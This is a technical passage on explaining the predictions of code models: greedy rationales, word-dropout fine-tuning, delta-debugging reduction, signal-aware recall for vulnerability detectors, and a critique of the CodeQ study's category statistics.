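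The two transformers differed on incomplete strings. When a model sees only a single 1, the correct probability that the majority is 1 is 0.60. With three 1s and no 0s, it is 0.79. The transformer trained with word dropout came close to the correct probabilities, while the ordinary one's output did not reflect the uncertainty. Accuracy on complete inputs therefore does not guarantee that a model's output on fragments is meaningful.

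Khati and colleagues applied the same remedy to code. They fine-tuned codeparrot-small, a Python completion model, for 60,000 steps with a word-dropout rate of 0.5. If this means that each token had a 50% chance of being dropped, a 500-token program would almost always keep between 215 and 285 tokens, and a ten-token rationale would still be out of distribution. If the rate refers to the share of training examples with missing tokens, as in the recipe for GPT-2, short fragments would have been common enough in training.

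### A different model

Fine-tuning changes the model's parameters, so the rationale describes the fine-tuned model rather than the one that made the original prediction. The two may predict the same token from the full program for different reasons. A developer who wants to explain a deployed coding assistant would have to deploy the fine-tuned version or show that the two behave alike. Checking that they agree on complete programs is necessary, but the majority-language experiment shows that such agreement is weak evidence that they behave alike.

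In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) recommend training the model on fragments, even though they agree that once fragments are familiar inputs, "we would be talking about a different model". They argue that explanations of the original model are worse, because its output on fragments depends on arbitrary factors such as the random starting values of its parameters. In their example, a model learns to classify single words, and the explanation compares its output on a word with its output on a mask token. The mask token never appeared in the classification data, so the model's output on it has nothing to do with what the model learned from that data.

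Hase and colleagues tested the effect of training on fragments using the SNLI benchmark, where a classifier judges whether one sentence follows from another. For each text, they drew random small subsets of words and kept the best. The ordinary classifier's confidence in its original label was on average 1.5 percentage points higher on these subsets than on the full text, while confidence was 15.4 points lower for a classifier trained on fragments. They conclude that sufficient subsets are easier to find when fragments are unfamiliar, because the model's confidence is then easier to push to an extreme. Training on fragments reduced accuracy on complete texts by only 0.7 points on average across six datasets.

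The same kind of training made rationales shorter for GPT-2 but made small sufficient subsets harder to find for the SNLI classifier. Both results are possible because a model that wasn't trained on fragments can either fail to predict the correct token from one, as with the repeated "the", or confidently predict a label from too little evidence.

One objection is that fragments that fool the ordinary model still show how that model behaves. A security team might want to know that three stray tokens make its detector report a flaw. This helps test the detector's robustness, but it doesn't show why the detector flagged the complete function.

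Bassan and colleagues also worry that random word dropout, which gives no guidance on which tokens to hide or how many, may hide critical ones and harm the model. Closed coding assistants also can't be fine-tuned, because their parameters are private.

### Two opposite cases

A rationale and a set of scores can disagree even when the model handles fragments perfectly, as two invented cases show. In both, two tokens matter, and the model makes the original prediction only when that prediction's probability is 0.9.

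| | Either token is enough | Both tokens are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Probability with neither token | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Probability with one of them | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Probability with both | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Occlusion scores | 0 and 0 | 0.8 and 0.8 |
| Shapley values | 0.4 and 0.4 | 0.4 and 0.4 |
| Smallest rationale | One token, whichever the search picks | Both tokens |

The repeated `height` in the discussion of occlusion is an example of the first case. The second could arise in a vulnerability detector that compares an array's size with a loop's limit. A size of `10` and a limit of `11` are harmless alone, but together they cause an overflow.

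Shapley values are the same whether the two tokens are interchangeable or depend on each other, so a developer cannot use them to distinguish these cases. Occlusion distinguishes them, but it gives both tokens a score of zero when they are interchangeable. The rationale also distinguishes them and shows directly how much evidence the prediction requires, but it leaves out one of the tokens when they are interchangeable.

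Greedy search handles the first case easily but can go wrong in the second. At the first step, adding either `10` or `11` alone leaves the probability at 0.1. If a word in a comment raises it to 0.11, the search adds that word instead. It may keep adding such distractors until no remaining one raises the probability and a tie-break selects `10` or `11`. The next step then adds the other number.

### Misleading rationales

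The distractors in that example stay in the final rationale because greedy search never removes a token it has added. A reader would see perhaps four tokens and couldn't tell from the rationale which two were irrelevant. This seems to happen in practice. When Vafa and colleagues inserted an irrelevant sentence into passages, more than half of the greedy rationales for GPT-2 contained at least one word from it, even after fine-tuning.

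Local search can correct early mistakes. Hase and colleagues propose a version that starts from ten random subsets of a fixed size, tries small changes to each, and keeps a change only if it improves the result. It was the only method they tested that consistently did better than drawing subsets at random, but they did not test greedy rationalization, and they used only text classifiers. The user also has to choose the subset size in advance, so finding the smallest sufficient subset would take several searches.

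Even when several rationales would be sufficient for a prediction, the search returns only one. A developer could wrongly conclude that the model did not use the omitted tokens, or that changing the selected ones would change the prediction. Excluding the first rationale's tokens would reveal some alternatives, but would require another full search.

The stopping rule can also hide a large loss of confidence. In the majority language, a perfect model is certain of the final digit when it has all 17 digits. Its greedy rationale for the answer "1" would contain only the equals sign and a single 1, because a probability of 0.60 is enough to make "1" the most probable token. The rationale would leave out the other 16 digits, which raise that probability from 0.60 to 1.

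A stricter rule would help a little. *Short-Context Dominance* (2025) measures a related quantity, the shortest stretch of recent text from which a model predicts the next token correctly, and also requires the top token's probability to exceed the second-highest by more than 0.2. In the majority language, a single 1 gives a gap of just under 0.2 and would narrowly fail. Two 1s would pass, with a probability of 0.70 for the top token. The rationale would still contain only two of the 17 digits, so it makes sense to report the remaining probability next to any rationale.

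The rule also assumes that the token being explained was the model's top choice. Coding assistants often pick tokens at random according to their probabilities, which varies their output. Khati and colleagues generated 30 continuations for each prompt. If the model gave `return` a probability of 0.5 and the assistant picked `yield` at 0.3, even the full context would fail the test for `yield`. The search would add every token and still not reach its stopping point.

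### The cost of a search

Khati and colleagues chose greedy rationalization over KernelSHAP partly because of the computation involved. They estimate that KernelSHAP needs 2p + 2,048 runs of the model for an input of p tokens, or 3,048 runs for 500 tokens. Greedy search needs almost p runs for every token it adds to the rationale. With a 500-token input, adding ten tokens takes 500 + 499 + … + 491 = 4,955 runs, and KernelSHAP needs fewer runs than greedy search once the rationale has more than six tokens.

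But the runs differ greatly in input length. In greedy search, each run takes one token in the first round and ten in the tenth, while KernelSHAP uses inputs up to the full length. The last column below multiplies the number of runs by their input length, assuming that KernelSHAP masks tokens without shortening the input and that occlusion deletes them.

| Method, for a 500-token input | Runs of the model | Tokens per run | Total tokens processed |
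|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 501 | 499–500 | 250,000 |
| KernelSHAP | 3,048 | 500 | 1,524,000 |
| Greedy search, 5 steps | 2,490 | 1–5 | 7,460 |
| Greedy search, 10 steps | 4,955 | 1–10 | 27,170 |
| Greedy search, 50 steps | 23,775 | 1–50 | 595,850 |

By this measure, a ten-token rationale takes about a fiftieth as much computation as KernelSHAP and less than occlusion. The advantage shrinks quickly as the rationale grows. Vafa and colleagues calculate that greedy search takes at most a constant multiple of the computation for a single full prediction, as long as the rationale's length grows no faster than the cube root of the context's length.

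Short inputs reduce running time by a smaller proportion than they reduce the token count, because every run has a fixed overhead. On the templated passages, greedy search took an average of 0.30 seconds with short inputs and 1.22 seconds when the model processed the full text with the unselected tokens masked. Exhaustive search took over a minute, even on passages with short rationales.

These figures are for one predicted token. A 100-token completion needs 100 rationales, or roughly half a million short runs if each rationale has ten tokens. Fine-tuning takes additional compute, but only once per model.

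### Models that select their own evidence

An alternative to searching after the fact is to train a model that selects its evidence before it predicts. Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, introduced such a model for product reviews. It has two networks. The generator reads the whole review and selects some of the words, and the encoder predicts the rating from the selected words alone. Training minimises the sum of three terms:

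```
cost = squared error of the predicted rating
     + λ₁ · number of selected words
     + λ₂ · number of switches between selected and unselected words
```

The λ₁ term keeps the selection short, and the λ₂ term favours whole phrases over scattered words. The generator has no labels for the correct words. It samples selections, and training makes those with a low total loss more likely.

Lei and colleagues tested the model on beer reviews with separate ratings for appearance, smell and other aspects. For appearance, it selected 14% of the words, and 96% of these came from sentences that human annotators had marked as describing appearance. An attention-based model that selected a similar share reached 81%. These percentages measure plausibility. The argument for faithfulness comes from the model's design, because the encoder receives only the selected words and cannot use the others.

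That guarantee does not cover the generator, which reads the whole input and does not explain its choices. It could in effect settle on a rating first and then select words that convey it, a concern that Hase and colleagues take from Jacovi and Goldberg. Plyler, Green and Chi (2022), in *Making a (Counterfactual) Difference One Rationale at a Time*, describe another problem, which is that beers that smell good usually taste good too, so a model may rate the smell from words about the taste. The rationale would then correctly show which words the model used, even though the model had learned the wrong thing.

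*UNIREX* (Chan, Sanjabi and colleagues, 2022) reports that hiding most of the input also tends to make predictions worse. Its system lets the predictor read the full text and trains a separate extractor alongside it. The training rewards the pair when the selected words preserve the prediction and when removing them lowers its probability. It can also reward resemblance to rationales that people have marked. This makes the explanations more convincing, but a developer could no longer treat their resemblance to human reasoning as evidence about how the predictor works.

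Bassan and colleagues train a single network with two outputs, a prediction and a selection of input features. The network processes each training input in full and then with only the selected features, and training penalises changes in the prediction and unnecessary features. The network therefore learns from the fragments it selects instead of random ones. Once trained, it produces a rationale in one run, without a search. Like word dropout, this method creates a new model and cannot explain an existing one.

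All these systems are for classification, where each text has one label and needs one rationale. They could suit vulnerability detectors, which produce one label per function. Vafa and colleagues explain why the approach does not carry over to next-token prediction. A next-token model makes a prediction at every position, and each prediction needs its own rationale. To save computation, a transformer computes one vector per token and reuses it for all later predictions.

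This sharing lets information from hidden tokens leak into a prediction. Suppose the rationale for the next token consists of `␣*` and `␣height`, while the rationale for predicting `␣*` included `␣width`. The vectors the model reuses already contain information from `␣width`, so the prediction would depend on a token outside its own rationale. Computing separate vectors for every prediction would stop the leak, but the computation would grow with the cube of the text's length instead of the square. For 1,000 tokens, that is roughly a thousand times as much computation.

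Vafa and colleagues also show that the two approaches have nearly the same objective. A trained selector usually assigns probabilities to many subsets, but the best one would always choose the subset that minimizes λ|S| − log p(y | x_S). This is a softer version of their own objective because it trades sufficiency against length instead of requiring sufficiency. If the penalty λ is large, the best choice may be an empty rationale.

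### Optimising a mask

Gradients offer a way to extract rationales from an existing classifier without a search over subsets or a second network. Brinner and Zarrieß (2023), in *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization*, give each word a mask value λ_i between 0 and 1. A value of 1 keeps the word's embedding x_i, a value of 0 replaces it with a padding embedding b_i, and values in between blend the two:

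```
masked input = λ_i · x_i + (1 − λ_i) · b_i
complement   = (1 − λ_i) · x_i + λ_i · b_i
```

The method then uses gradients to adjust the mask, raising the probability of the original label on the masked input and lowering it on the complement, which is everything the mask left out. A penalty keeps the mask small. Each word's mask value also influences its neighbours' values, so the mask tends to cover connected passages.

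The complement, meaning the tokens outside the mask, addresses one weakness of greedy rationales. If either of two tokens is enough to produce the label and the mask keeps only one, the other stays in the complement and still produces the label. The optimisation therefore pushes both into the mask. A developer gets all the evidence instead of one sufficient piece, but can no longer tell from the result how few tokens would have been enough.

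On film reviews, the passages the method selected matched those marked by annotators better than the passages from any other method tested, though all the scores were low. The method scored 0.163, compared with 0.125 for occlusion, 0.079 for Shapley values and 0.076 for LIME, on a measure that counts a passage as found if it overlaps enough with a marked one.

Shapley values did better on faithfulness. Removing the highest-ranked words lowered the probability of the correct label by an average of 0.73 with Shapley values and 0.52 with the mask. Brinner and Zarrieß consider this unsurprising because they estimate Shapley values by adding words one after another and recording the change, which closely resembles the test.

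Building one rationale requires hundreds of forward and backward passes, which take two to three minutes for BERT. The method also needs access to the model's gradients. Like the embeddings on the path of integrated gradients, its blended embeddings don't correspond to any real text.

The method favours connected passages, which may suit reviews better than programs, where an array can be declared fifty lines above the loop that overruns it. The formula works with any measure of distance between tokens, so a version for code could treat tokens as neighbours when they are close in the syntax tree or refer to the same variable. Brinner and Zarrieß tested the method only on text and images.

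## Reducing a program until the prediction changes

Greedy rationalization builds a rationale by adding tokens. The opposite approach starts with the whole program and deletes tokens as long as the prediction stays the same. Software testers already used an algorithm like this to shrink an input that crashes a program to the part that triggers the crash.

### Delta debugging

The algorithm is Andreas Zeller and Ralf Hildebrandt's delta debugging. Its first use, according to Suneja and colleagues, was to shorten bug reports for the Mozilla browser. It needs an oracle, a yes-or-no test for each candidate input. For a crash, the oracle is "the program still crashes", and for a code model it is "the model still predicts the same". The search works as follows:

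1. Split the current input into n pieces, starting with n = 2.
2. Test each piece alone. If one passes, keep only that piece and start again with n = 2.
3. Otherwise, test the input with each piece removed in turn. If one of these passes, continue with it and lower n by one, though never below 2.
4. If nothing passes, double n, up to one piece per token. Stop when the pieces are already single tokens.

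Take the ten tokens of the area function. Suppose that, among the fragments the search tries, the model predicts "height" only from those that contain both `␣height` and the `␣width` after `return`:

| Current input | Pieces | What passes |
|---|---|---|
| All ten tokens | 2 | The second half alone |
| `␣height` `):` `␣return` `␣width` `␣*` | 2 | Nothing |
| The same | 4 | The input without `):` |
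| `␣height` `␣return` `␣width` `␣*` | 3 | The input without `␣return` |
| `␣height` `␣width` `␣*` | 2 | Nothing |
| The same | 3 | The input without `␣*` |
| `␣height` `␣width` | 2 | Nothing, so the search stops |

Not counting repeats, the search tests 15 fragments. Its result is 1-minimal, which means that removing any single remaining token changes the prediction.

A 1-minimal result need not be the smallest one. *WheaCha* (Wang, Wang and Wang, 2021) describes a network that predicted the name `addItem` for a Java method. Delta debugging stopped at five tokens, `size`, `return`, `mItems`, `add` and `position`, because removing any one of them changed the prediction. Yet `mItems` and `add` alone were enough to produce `addItem`. The search missed this pair because the network is not monotone, meaning that adding tokens to a sufficient fragment can change the prediction.

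### Method names and misused variables

Rabin, Hellendoorn and Alipour (2021), in *Understanding Neural Code Intelligence through Program Simplification*, applied delta debugging to four networks in a tool called Sivand. Two of them, code2vec and code2seq, predicted the name of a Java method from its body. The other two, a recurrent network and a transformer, looked for a misused variable in a Python function and pointed to the variable that should replace it. These are the averages for correct predictions:

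| Model | Task | Removable tokens deleted | Candidates tried | Candidates that kept the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| code2vec | Method name | 62% | 351 | 34 |
| code2seq | Method name | 61% | 355 | 34 |
| Recurrent network | Misused variable | 94% | 237 | 31 |
| Transformer | Misused variable | 89% | 241 | 30 |

The word "removable" matters for the misused-variable task, where the search had to keep every occurrence of a variable because any of them could be the answer. In the naming task, the reduced method had to parse, and only about 37 of the roughly 350 candidates did. About 34 of those 37 kept the prediction, so far more deletions failed because the result didn't parse than because the prediction changed. Many of the brackets and keywords left in a reduced method are there because it had to parse, so they aren't evidence of what the network used.

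In one example, code2vec correctly named an Android method `onCreate`. Sivand, deleting single characters this time, cut the body to `s.onCreate();`. The Android-specific calls were gone, and only the `s` was left of `super`, which a programmer would recognize as a sign that the method overrides another of the same name. The network's confidence was 0.99 after the loss of `super`, fell to 0.46, rose to 0.86 as Sivand deleted more characters, and ended at 0.79.

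Programs shrank about as much when the prediction was wrong as when it was correct (65% and 63% on average), so a very short result doesn't indicate that the model made a mistake. Different models could also depend on different parts of the same program. In a function that passed `mtime` where `name` belonged, the recurrent network's reduced program centred on the faulty call, while the transformer's centred on a later assignment to `mtime`.

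### Deleting whole grammatical units

Deleting tokens one at a time mostly produces candidates that don't parse. In *Syntax-Guided Program Reduction for Understanding Neural Code Intelligence Models*, Rabin, Hussain and Alipour (2022) therefore switched to Perses, a reducer that works on the syntax tree. It deletes a node and everything below it only where the grammar allows, and stops when it can't delete another node without changing the prediction. The resulting program is called "1-tree-minimal".

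Every candidate is then a valid program, compared with about 10% in the token-level search. In tests on code2vec and code2seq, the syntax-guided version removed 20% more tokens on average and took about half the time (8 minutes instead of 17 for methods of around 100 lines). *AutoDiDact* (2026), a more recent reducer for failing programs, infers the units and their nesting from the failing input, without a grammar.

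The explanation depends on the unit being deleted. For one method that code2seq named `main`, deleting characters left the identifier `Main` in the body, deleting tokens left the argument `args`, and deleting tree nodes left the method's signature. Rabin and colleagues present these as multiple explanations of one prediction.

They also tested whether the surviving tokens mattered in the complete program by renaming variables to `var`. Renaming an arbitrary variable changed 11–14% of predictions. Renaming a variable that often survived reduction changed 15–38%, depending on the network and the reducer. These variables therefore matter more than others, but renaming them usually left the prediction unchanged.

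### Does the flaw survive the reduction?

Suneja and colleagues' method, prediction-preserving input minimization (P2IM), produced the introduction's example of a detector that kept flagging a function after its overflow was removed. P2IM applies delta debugging to each vulnerable function that a detector has correctly flagged. Each reduced version must compile, keep the detector's label, and contain either the original flaw or none, which rules out versions where the deletions introduced a new flaw. Infer, a conventional bug finder, does most of the checking.

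If the flaw is missing from the final program, the detector didn't need it. Suneja and colleagues turn this into a measure called signal-aware recall (SAR):

```
recall = TP / (TP + FN)
SAR    = TP′ / (TP + FN)
```

TP is the number of vulnerable functions the detector flags, FN the number it misses, and TP′ the number of flagged functions that still contain their flaw after reduction. If a detector flags 95 of 100 vulnerable functions and the flaw survives in 58, recall is 95% and SAR is 58%. The table gives recall followed by SAR, in percent:

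| Dataset | Convolutional network | Recurrent network | Graph network |
|---|---|---|---|
| s-bAbI (synthetic, buffer overflows only) | 95.4 → 58.4 | 95.9 → 59.6 | 99.7 → 62.7 |
| Juliet (synthetic, many kinds of flaw) | 99.9 → 77.0 | 98.6 → 76.0 | 99.9 → 76.8 |
| Functions from GitHub projects | 54.9 → 46.2 | 61.8 → 52.4 | 69.8 → 60.8 |

On the synthetic data, the flaw survived in largely the same functions for all three networks, with an overlap of 91% on s-bAbI and 97% on Juliet. The networks have very different designs, so the likely cause is a regularity in the datasets that all three learned.

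Suneja and colleagues regard SAR as an upper bound on how far a detector relies on real flaws, because an even smaller program might have lost the flaw. About 14% of the flagged Juliet functions couldn't be reduced at all, mostly because they needed Windows files that the researchers' Linux system lacked, and these presumably counted in the detector's favour. But SAR can also be too low. If the flaw and an unrelated cue are each enough for the label, the order of deletion determines which one remains, so a detector that used both may get no credit.

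In a follow-up, *Data-Driven and SE-assisted AI Model Signal-Awareness Enhancement and Introspection*, Suneja, Zhuang and colleagues (2021) tried to raise SAR by adding reduced programs to the training data. With a stricter check for the flaw, the graph network's SAR on s-bAbI rose from about 45% of its recall to 96%. Adding the same amount of ordinary training data didn't have this effect. On real code the ratio improved by only 13%. The new training examples included reduced programs that had lost their flaw and were labelled "healthy", so the training closely resembled the test. The gain may therefore overstate how much the networks improved at analysing complete functions.

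### What later work found

Most of these older networks learned a single task from scratch, but later models with general pre-training can also often do without much of their input. *LEANCODE* (2025) reports that cutting half of the code lowered performance by at most 5.5% on code search and 11% on summarisation. These drops may be small partly because the models have a 512-token limit, so shortening a long function lets them read code that was previously cut off. *Natural Is The Best* (2024) found that removing method signatures or variables hurt CodeBERT and CodeT5 the most, and removing symbols such as brackets hurt them the least. Results for GPT-4 were similar.

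In *How Much Prompt Is Enough?*, Alfageeh, Gopinath and Alipour (2026) used delta debugging to shorten a prompt for six language models with 8 to 72 billion parameters. The prompt was a 1,749-character worked example that showed the models how to turn requests for Python functions into logical expressions. On average, 65% of its characters could be deleted without changing the output on two test cases, and the most could be deleted with the two largest models. Because output can vary between runs, a shortened prompt had to pass this check twice. A single worked example is limited evidence about large models in general.

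Later studies that don't depend on minimal inputs support the suspicion that vulnerability detectors use the wrong evidence. Risse and Böhme (2023), in *Uncovering the Limits of Machine Learning for Automatic Vulnerability Detection*, found that leading detectors could not tell vulnerable functions from their patched versions. *From Lab to Reality* (2025) reports that trained detectors and off-the-shelf language models rarely made this distinction reliably on recent flaws. In *Top Score on the Wrong Exam* (2024), a simple classifier using only word counts reached an F1 of 0.86 on the BigVul dataset, compared with 0.96 for the best detector. On DiverseVul it reached only 0.11, compared with 0.48, so word counts are not a sufficient shortcut on every dataset. Line-level tests by Pintore and colleagues also suggest that harmless lines strongly influence predictions.

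Some shortcuts, such as function length, can't appear in any small set of tokens. In *Mitigating fix reversal*, Bian, Li and colleagues (2026) compared the scores that detectors give to a function before and after a security fix. Fixes usually add code, and in the PrimeVul training data longer functions are more often vulnerable (9.4% in the longest group, 0.3% in the shortest). When a fix lengthened a function by more than 15%, a fine-tuned CodeBERT rated the vulnerable version as riskier in only 26% of pairs. Padding a vulnerable function with comments could also raise its score. Rabin and colleagues had foreseen that if a model relies on something like the number of lines, their method either won't shrink the program much or will leave a remainder that is hard to interpret.

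### Deletion compared with addition

Deletion removes the distractors that greedy addition leaves in. The greedy search in the previous section ended with `␣*`, `␣height` and `␣width`, although the last two were enough. Delta debugging drops the asterisk, and it would also drop a stray comment word that the search had added early.

It is also easier to set up. Researchers usually run it on the original model without fine-tuning, and an oracle that compares labels doesn't need probabilities. But the candidates shrink from large parts of a real program to fragments as small and strange as those in a greedy search, so the compatibility problem remains without fine-tuning.

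Many of the candidates produced during reduction don't parse. Some models accept any sequence of tokens, so their predictions on broken code affect the search. Requiring valid code avoids this, but the result then keeps some tokens only so that the code parses. The model also has to process long inputs at the start, and in the worst case the number of candidates grows with the square of the program's length.

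### Nonsense that keeps the prediction

The few tokens left in a reduced program may not be the ones the model relies on. Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) showed why in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, by applying input reduction, guided by gradient scores, to three language tasks. One model had to answer "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" from a short text. It gave the same correct answer when the question was reduced to "did", and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91.

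Questions in this task shrank to 2.3 words on average. People's F1 score fell from 81 on the full questions to 32 on the reduced ones, and they found the reduced questions hardly more sensible than randomly chosen words. Feng and colleagues attribute these short reductions to overconfidence. Models are never trained to be unsure about meaningless input, so high confidence on a fragment is weak evidence that the fragment supports the answer. When they fine-tuned the models to be uncertain on reduced inputs, accuracy on normal questions stayed about the same, and the average reduced question grew to 5 words.

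Longpre, Lu and DuBois (2020), in *On the Transferability of Minimal Prediction Preserving Inputs in Question Answering*, dispute that explanation. When a model was retrained from a different random start, the leftover words overlapped by 57%, compared with 14% for random words. That much overlap would be unlikely if the leftovers were accidents of one overconfident model. The leftover words also helped models trained on other datasets, closing almost half of the gap between random fragments and full questions. Training models to be less confident on these words slightly lowered accuracy on other datasets. So some minimal inputs may contain a real signal that people can't recognise. Similarly, *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (2020) reports that seemingly meaningless border pixels were enough to train an accurate image classifier, because they are valid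 statistical patterns in the benchmark.

A fragment's readability is therefore an unreliable guide to whether it is good evidence about a model. In the `addItem` example, the statement `log("Add item;")` looks like a sensible clue and was enough for the prediction by itself, but deleting it from the full method barely changed the network's probabilities. Wang and colleagues therefore add a second condition, that the prediction must change when the selected code is removed from the program. They say Sivand's results almost never meet this condition.

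They also retrained four code models on fragments and repeated the explanations. Only 38–46% of Sivand's results stayed the same, compared with 92–97% of their own. The added fragments came from their own reduction procedure, which may have favoured its results. Even so, most of Sivand's minimal programs changed after retraining, so the originals depended at least partly on how models not trained on fragments react to broken code. Retraining on that scale took hundreds of people to check labels, but the second condition takes only one extra run per explanation. Failing it doesn't prove that the model ignored the tokens, since other code may have taken their place.

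## From token rationales to programming categories

Greedy search and program reduction produce local explanations, which each explain a single prediction. A global explanation describes how a model behaves in general, for example whether it tends to rely on comments or on variable names. According to *Bias Attribution in Filipino Language Models* (2025), global explanations are rare for generative language models because the possible inputs and outputs vary too much for one summary to cover.

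Khati and colleagues build a global explanation for code models out of many local ones. Their method, CodeQ, extracts a rationale for every token a model generates, sorts the rationale tokens into programming categories such as loops and punctuation, and combines the results across a dataset. The idea is sound, but several of their conclusions don't follow from their numbers.

### How CodeQ works

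Most of the results come from codeparrot-small, the Python model with 110 million parameters that the researchers fine-tuned with word dropout. They made four sets of 100 prompts from functions in popular GitHub projects. The first set contains only code: a function's signature and the start of its body. The second adds the docstring, which describes what the function does. The third contains the docstring and the signature, and the fourth contains only the docstring. Because the model's output varies between runs, it continued each prompt 30 times, which gave 12,000 programs.

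CodeQ then processes each program in three steps:

1. **Rationalization:** Greedy search finds a rationale for each generated token. CodeQ stores the results in a matrix that links every source token in a rationale to the target token it helped to predict.
2. **Mapping:** A parser assigns each code token to a category from the syntax tree, such as "operators" or "conditionals". Words in natural language get a word class, such as "noun" or "verb".
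3. **Reduction:** CodeQ combines the matrices from all programs and repetitions, for instance by taking the median, into one table of links between categories.

The final paper describes the entries in the token matrix as 0 or 1, although its results are probabilities. An earlier version of the study, *On Explaining (Large) Language Models For Code Using Global Code-Based Explanations* (Palacio, Khati and colleagues, 2025), describes each entry as a probability.

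In the area function, greedy search added `␣*`, `␣height` and `␣width` in that order, and the probability of "height" rose to 0.03, then 0.25, then 0.55. Suppose CodeQ records these three values. The asterisk is an operator, while the two names and the predicted token are identifiers. The category table then has one link from operators to identifiers, at 0.03, and two links from identifiers to identifiers, with a median of 0.40. It no longer shows that one name came from the parameter list and the other from the `return` statement.

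Khati and colleagues point out that the `if` in the introduction's rationale for `else` came from a natural-language part of the input, not from a conditional statement. A category label makes this visible, and thousands of labels could show whether the model often uses natural language this way.

### What the rationales contained

These are some of the 30 categories for the prompts that contain only code. The counts are averages per repetition of the 100 prompts, and the shares follow from them:

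| Category | Rationale tokens | Share of total | Median probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors | 180,000 | 30% | 0.063 |
| Expression | 117,000 | 19% | 0.060 |
| Identifiers | 69,300 | 11% | 0.065 |
| Structural | 69,100 | 11% | 0.064 |
| Nouns | 68,200 | 11% | 0.065 |
| Punctuation | 36,600 | 6% | 0.058 |
| Statements | 26,500 | 4% | 0.066 |
| Conditionals | 328 | 0.05% | 0.070 |
| Loops | 261 | 0.04% | 0.092 |

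Khati and colleagues conclude that the model relies on shallow syntax and seldom uses the logic of a program. They write that "structural" is the most common category by a large margin, with about 1.19 million occurrences, followed by "statements" with 469,000. In their table, however, "errors" and "expression" both rank above "structural". The figure for "structural" is 17 times as high in the text as in the table, but the figure for "expression" is only three times as high, so a change of scale cannot explain the difference. The figures in the text may include other sets of prompts, but the paper presents them as a summary of this table.

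The largest category, "errors", consists of text that the parser could not fit into the grammar. Palacio and colleagues note that it includes docstrings, though treating them separately barely changed the overall distribution. The prompts behind this table have no docstrings, so unfinished or malformed code probably accounts for many of the errors. Codeparrot-small solves only 3.8% of the tasks in HumanEval, a set of Python programming problems, on the first attempt. The size of the category is therefore better evidence of where the parser failed than of what the model relied on.

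The division into shallow and deep categories is also inconsistent. The table groups "structural" and "statements" with loops and conditionals under "semantic", but the discussion treats the first two as shallow syntax. Following the table's grouping would lead to a different conclusion from the same counts.

The links between categories change with the prompt. With only code in the prompt, the strongest link shown runs from exceptions to punctuation (0.647). With only a docstring, it runs from assertions to exceptions (0.490). Khati and colleagues see this as evidence that the model adapts its reasoning to the information available. But exceptions made up 43 of roughly 608,000 rationale tokens per repetition in the code-only set, so a few programs could account for the 0.647 link. Other links follow no clear trend. The link from nouns to object-oriented code was 0.138 with only code and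 0.185 with only a docstring, but 0.018 and 0.013 in the two sets with both.

The confidence intervals don't show whether such patterns would recur in other programs. The interval for "errors" is narrow, from 177,000 to 182,000, but it reflects variation among 30 repetitions of the same 100 prompts. A different 100 functions could give a very different count.

For test generation, the researchers used BART-large, a model that reads parts of a Java class and writes a unit test for one method, called the focal method. They fine-tuned it on pairs of methods and tests and analysed 1,000 examples. The focal method had the highest average probability as a source (0.5), which is reassuring because the test is supposed to check that method. Its signature (0.22) and the class (0.14) came next. The class's fields had the lowest probability (0.006) but supplied the most rationale tokens, about 11,000.

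Another oddity in this experiment is that the average test shrank from 83 tokens to 47 by the thirtieth repetition. Independent samples should show no such trend.

### Frequent in rationales or frequent in prompts?

A category can appear often in rationales just because it appears often in programs, and CodeQ's frequency table doesn't correct for this because it reports only raw counts. Suppose a prompt contains 50 punctuation marks and two loop keywords, and the rationale includes five of the marks and one of the keywords. The raw count for punctuation is five times as high. But the search selected 10% of the punctuation marks and 50% of the loop keywords, so a loop keyword was five times as likely to be selected.

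Haji Mohammadkhani, Tantithamthavorn and Hemmati (2022), in *Explaining Transformer-based Code Models*, applied the missing correction to attention scores by adding up the attention that two code models gave to each type of token and dividing by the number of tokens of that type. The table shows their results for CodeBERT, a model trained on code and text, as it wrote descriptions of Python functions. The middle column is worked backwards from their figures and is approximate because they averaged over six layers.

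| Type of token | Share of tokens | Share of attention before correction | Share after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method name | 2% | 9% | 46% |
| Method calls | 2% | 3% | 16% |
| Input variables | 12% | 15% | 12% |
| Local variables | 22% | 22% | 10% |
| Language keywords | 9% | 7% | 8% |
| Other, mostly punctuation and constants | 54% | 45% | 8% |

Before the correction, the model seems to focus on punctuation and constants. Afterwards, the method name ranks first, which makes sense for a model that describes what a method does. These are attention scores, which have weaknesses as explanations, but the same arithmetic applies to rationales. Codeparrot-small might still rely more on punctuation than on loops after such a correction, but we can't tell from the published counts.

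The uncorrected share shows which token types most of the evidence came from, and the corrected share shows how much a typical token of each type mattered. A claim that a model prefers syntax to program logic requires the corrected share.

### The sixfold increase

Khati and colleagues report that the median probability of a single rationale token was below 0.012, while most categories had medians of about 0.06 to 0.07. They interpret the difference as a sixfold increase in signal, with individually weak tokens having a substantial influence together.

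The paper describes each category figure as the median of all the token probabilities in that category. If that is correct, grouping tokens cannot produce this increase. At least half the tokens in a category have a probability at or above its median, and categories with medians above 0.05 contain more than 99% of the rationale tokens in the table. About half of all tokens must therefore have probabilities above 0.05, which is incompatible with an overall median of 0.012.

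The two figures probably measure different things. In the earlier version, Palacio and colleagues found that probabilities in the common categories clustered around 0.01, while most category means were around 0.06. A few large values can cause such a gap. If nine tokens have a probability of 0.01 and a tenth has 0.51, the median is 0.01 and the mean is 0.06. Comparing the median with the mean would then give a sixfold increase even without grouping the tokens.

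A low probability also doesn't necessarily mean that a token contributes little to the prediction. If CodeQ records the target's probability after each addition, the first tokens in a long search will have low values because the rationale is still incomplete. In the area function, `␣*` would get 0.03 even if the model could not predict "height" without it.

### The entropy argument

Khati and colleagues support their categories with a calculation of entropy, which measures how unpredictable a distribution is. If outcome i has probability p_i, the entropy in bits is:

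```
H = −Σ p_i log₂ p_i
```

Entropy is zero when one outcome is certain and highest, at log₂ n, when n outcomes are equally likely. Across the four sets of prompts, the reported entropy fell from 18.18–20.89 bits for tokens to 9.74–9.98 bits for categories, a drop of 46–52%. The researchers consider this evidence that the categories capture "genuine, structured reasoning patterns" and that the increase in probability was not an artefact of aggregation.

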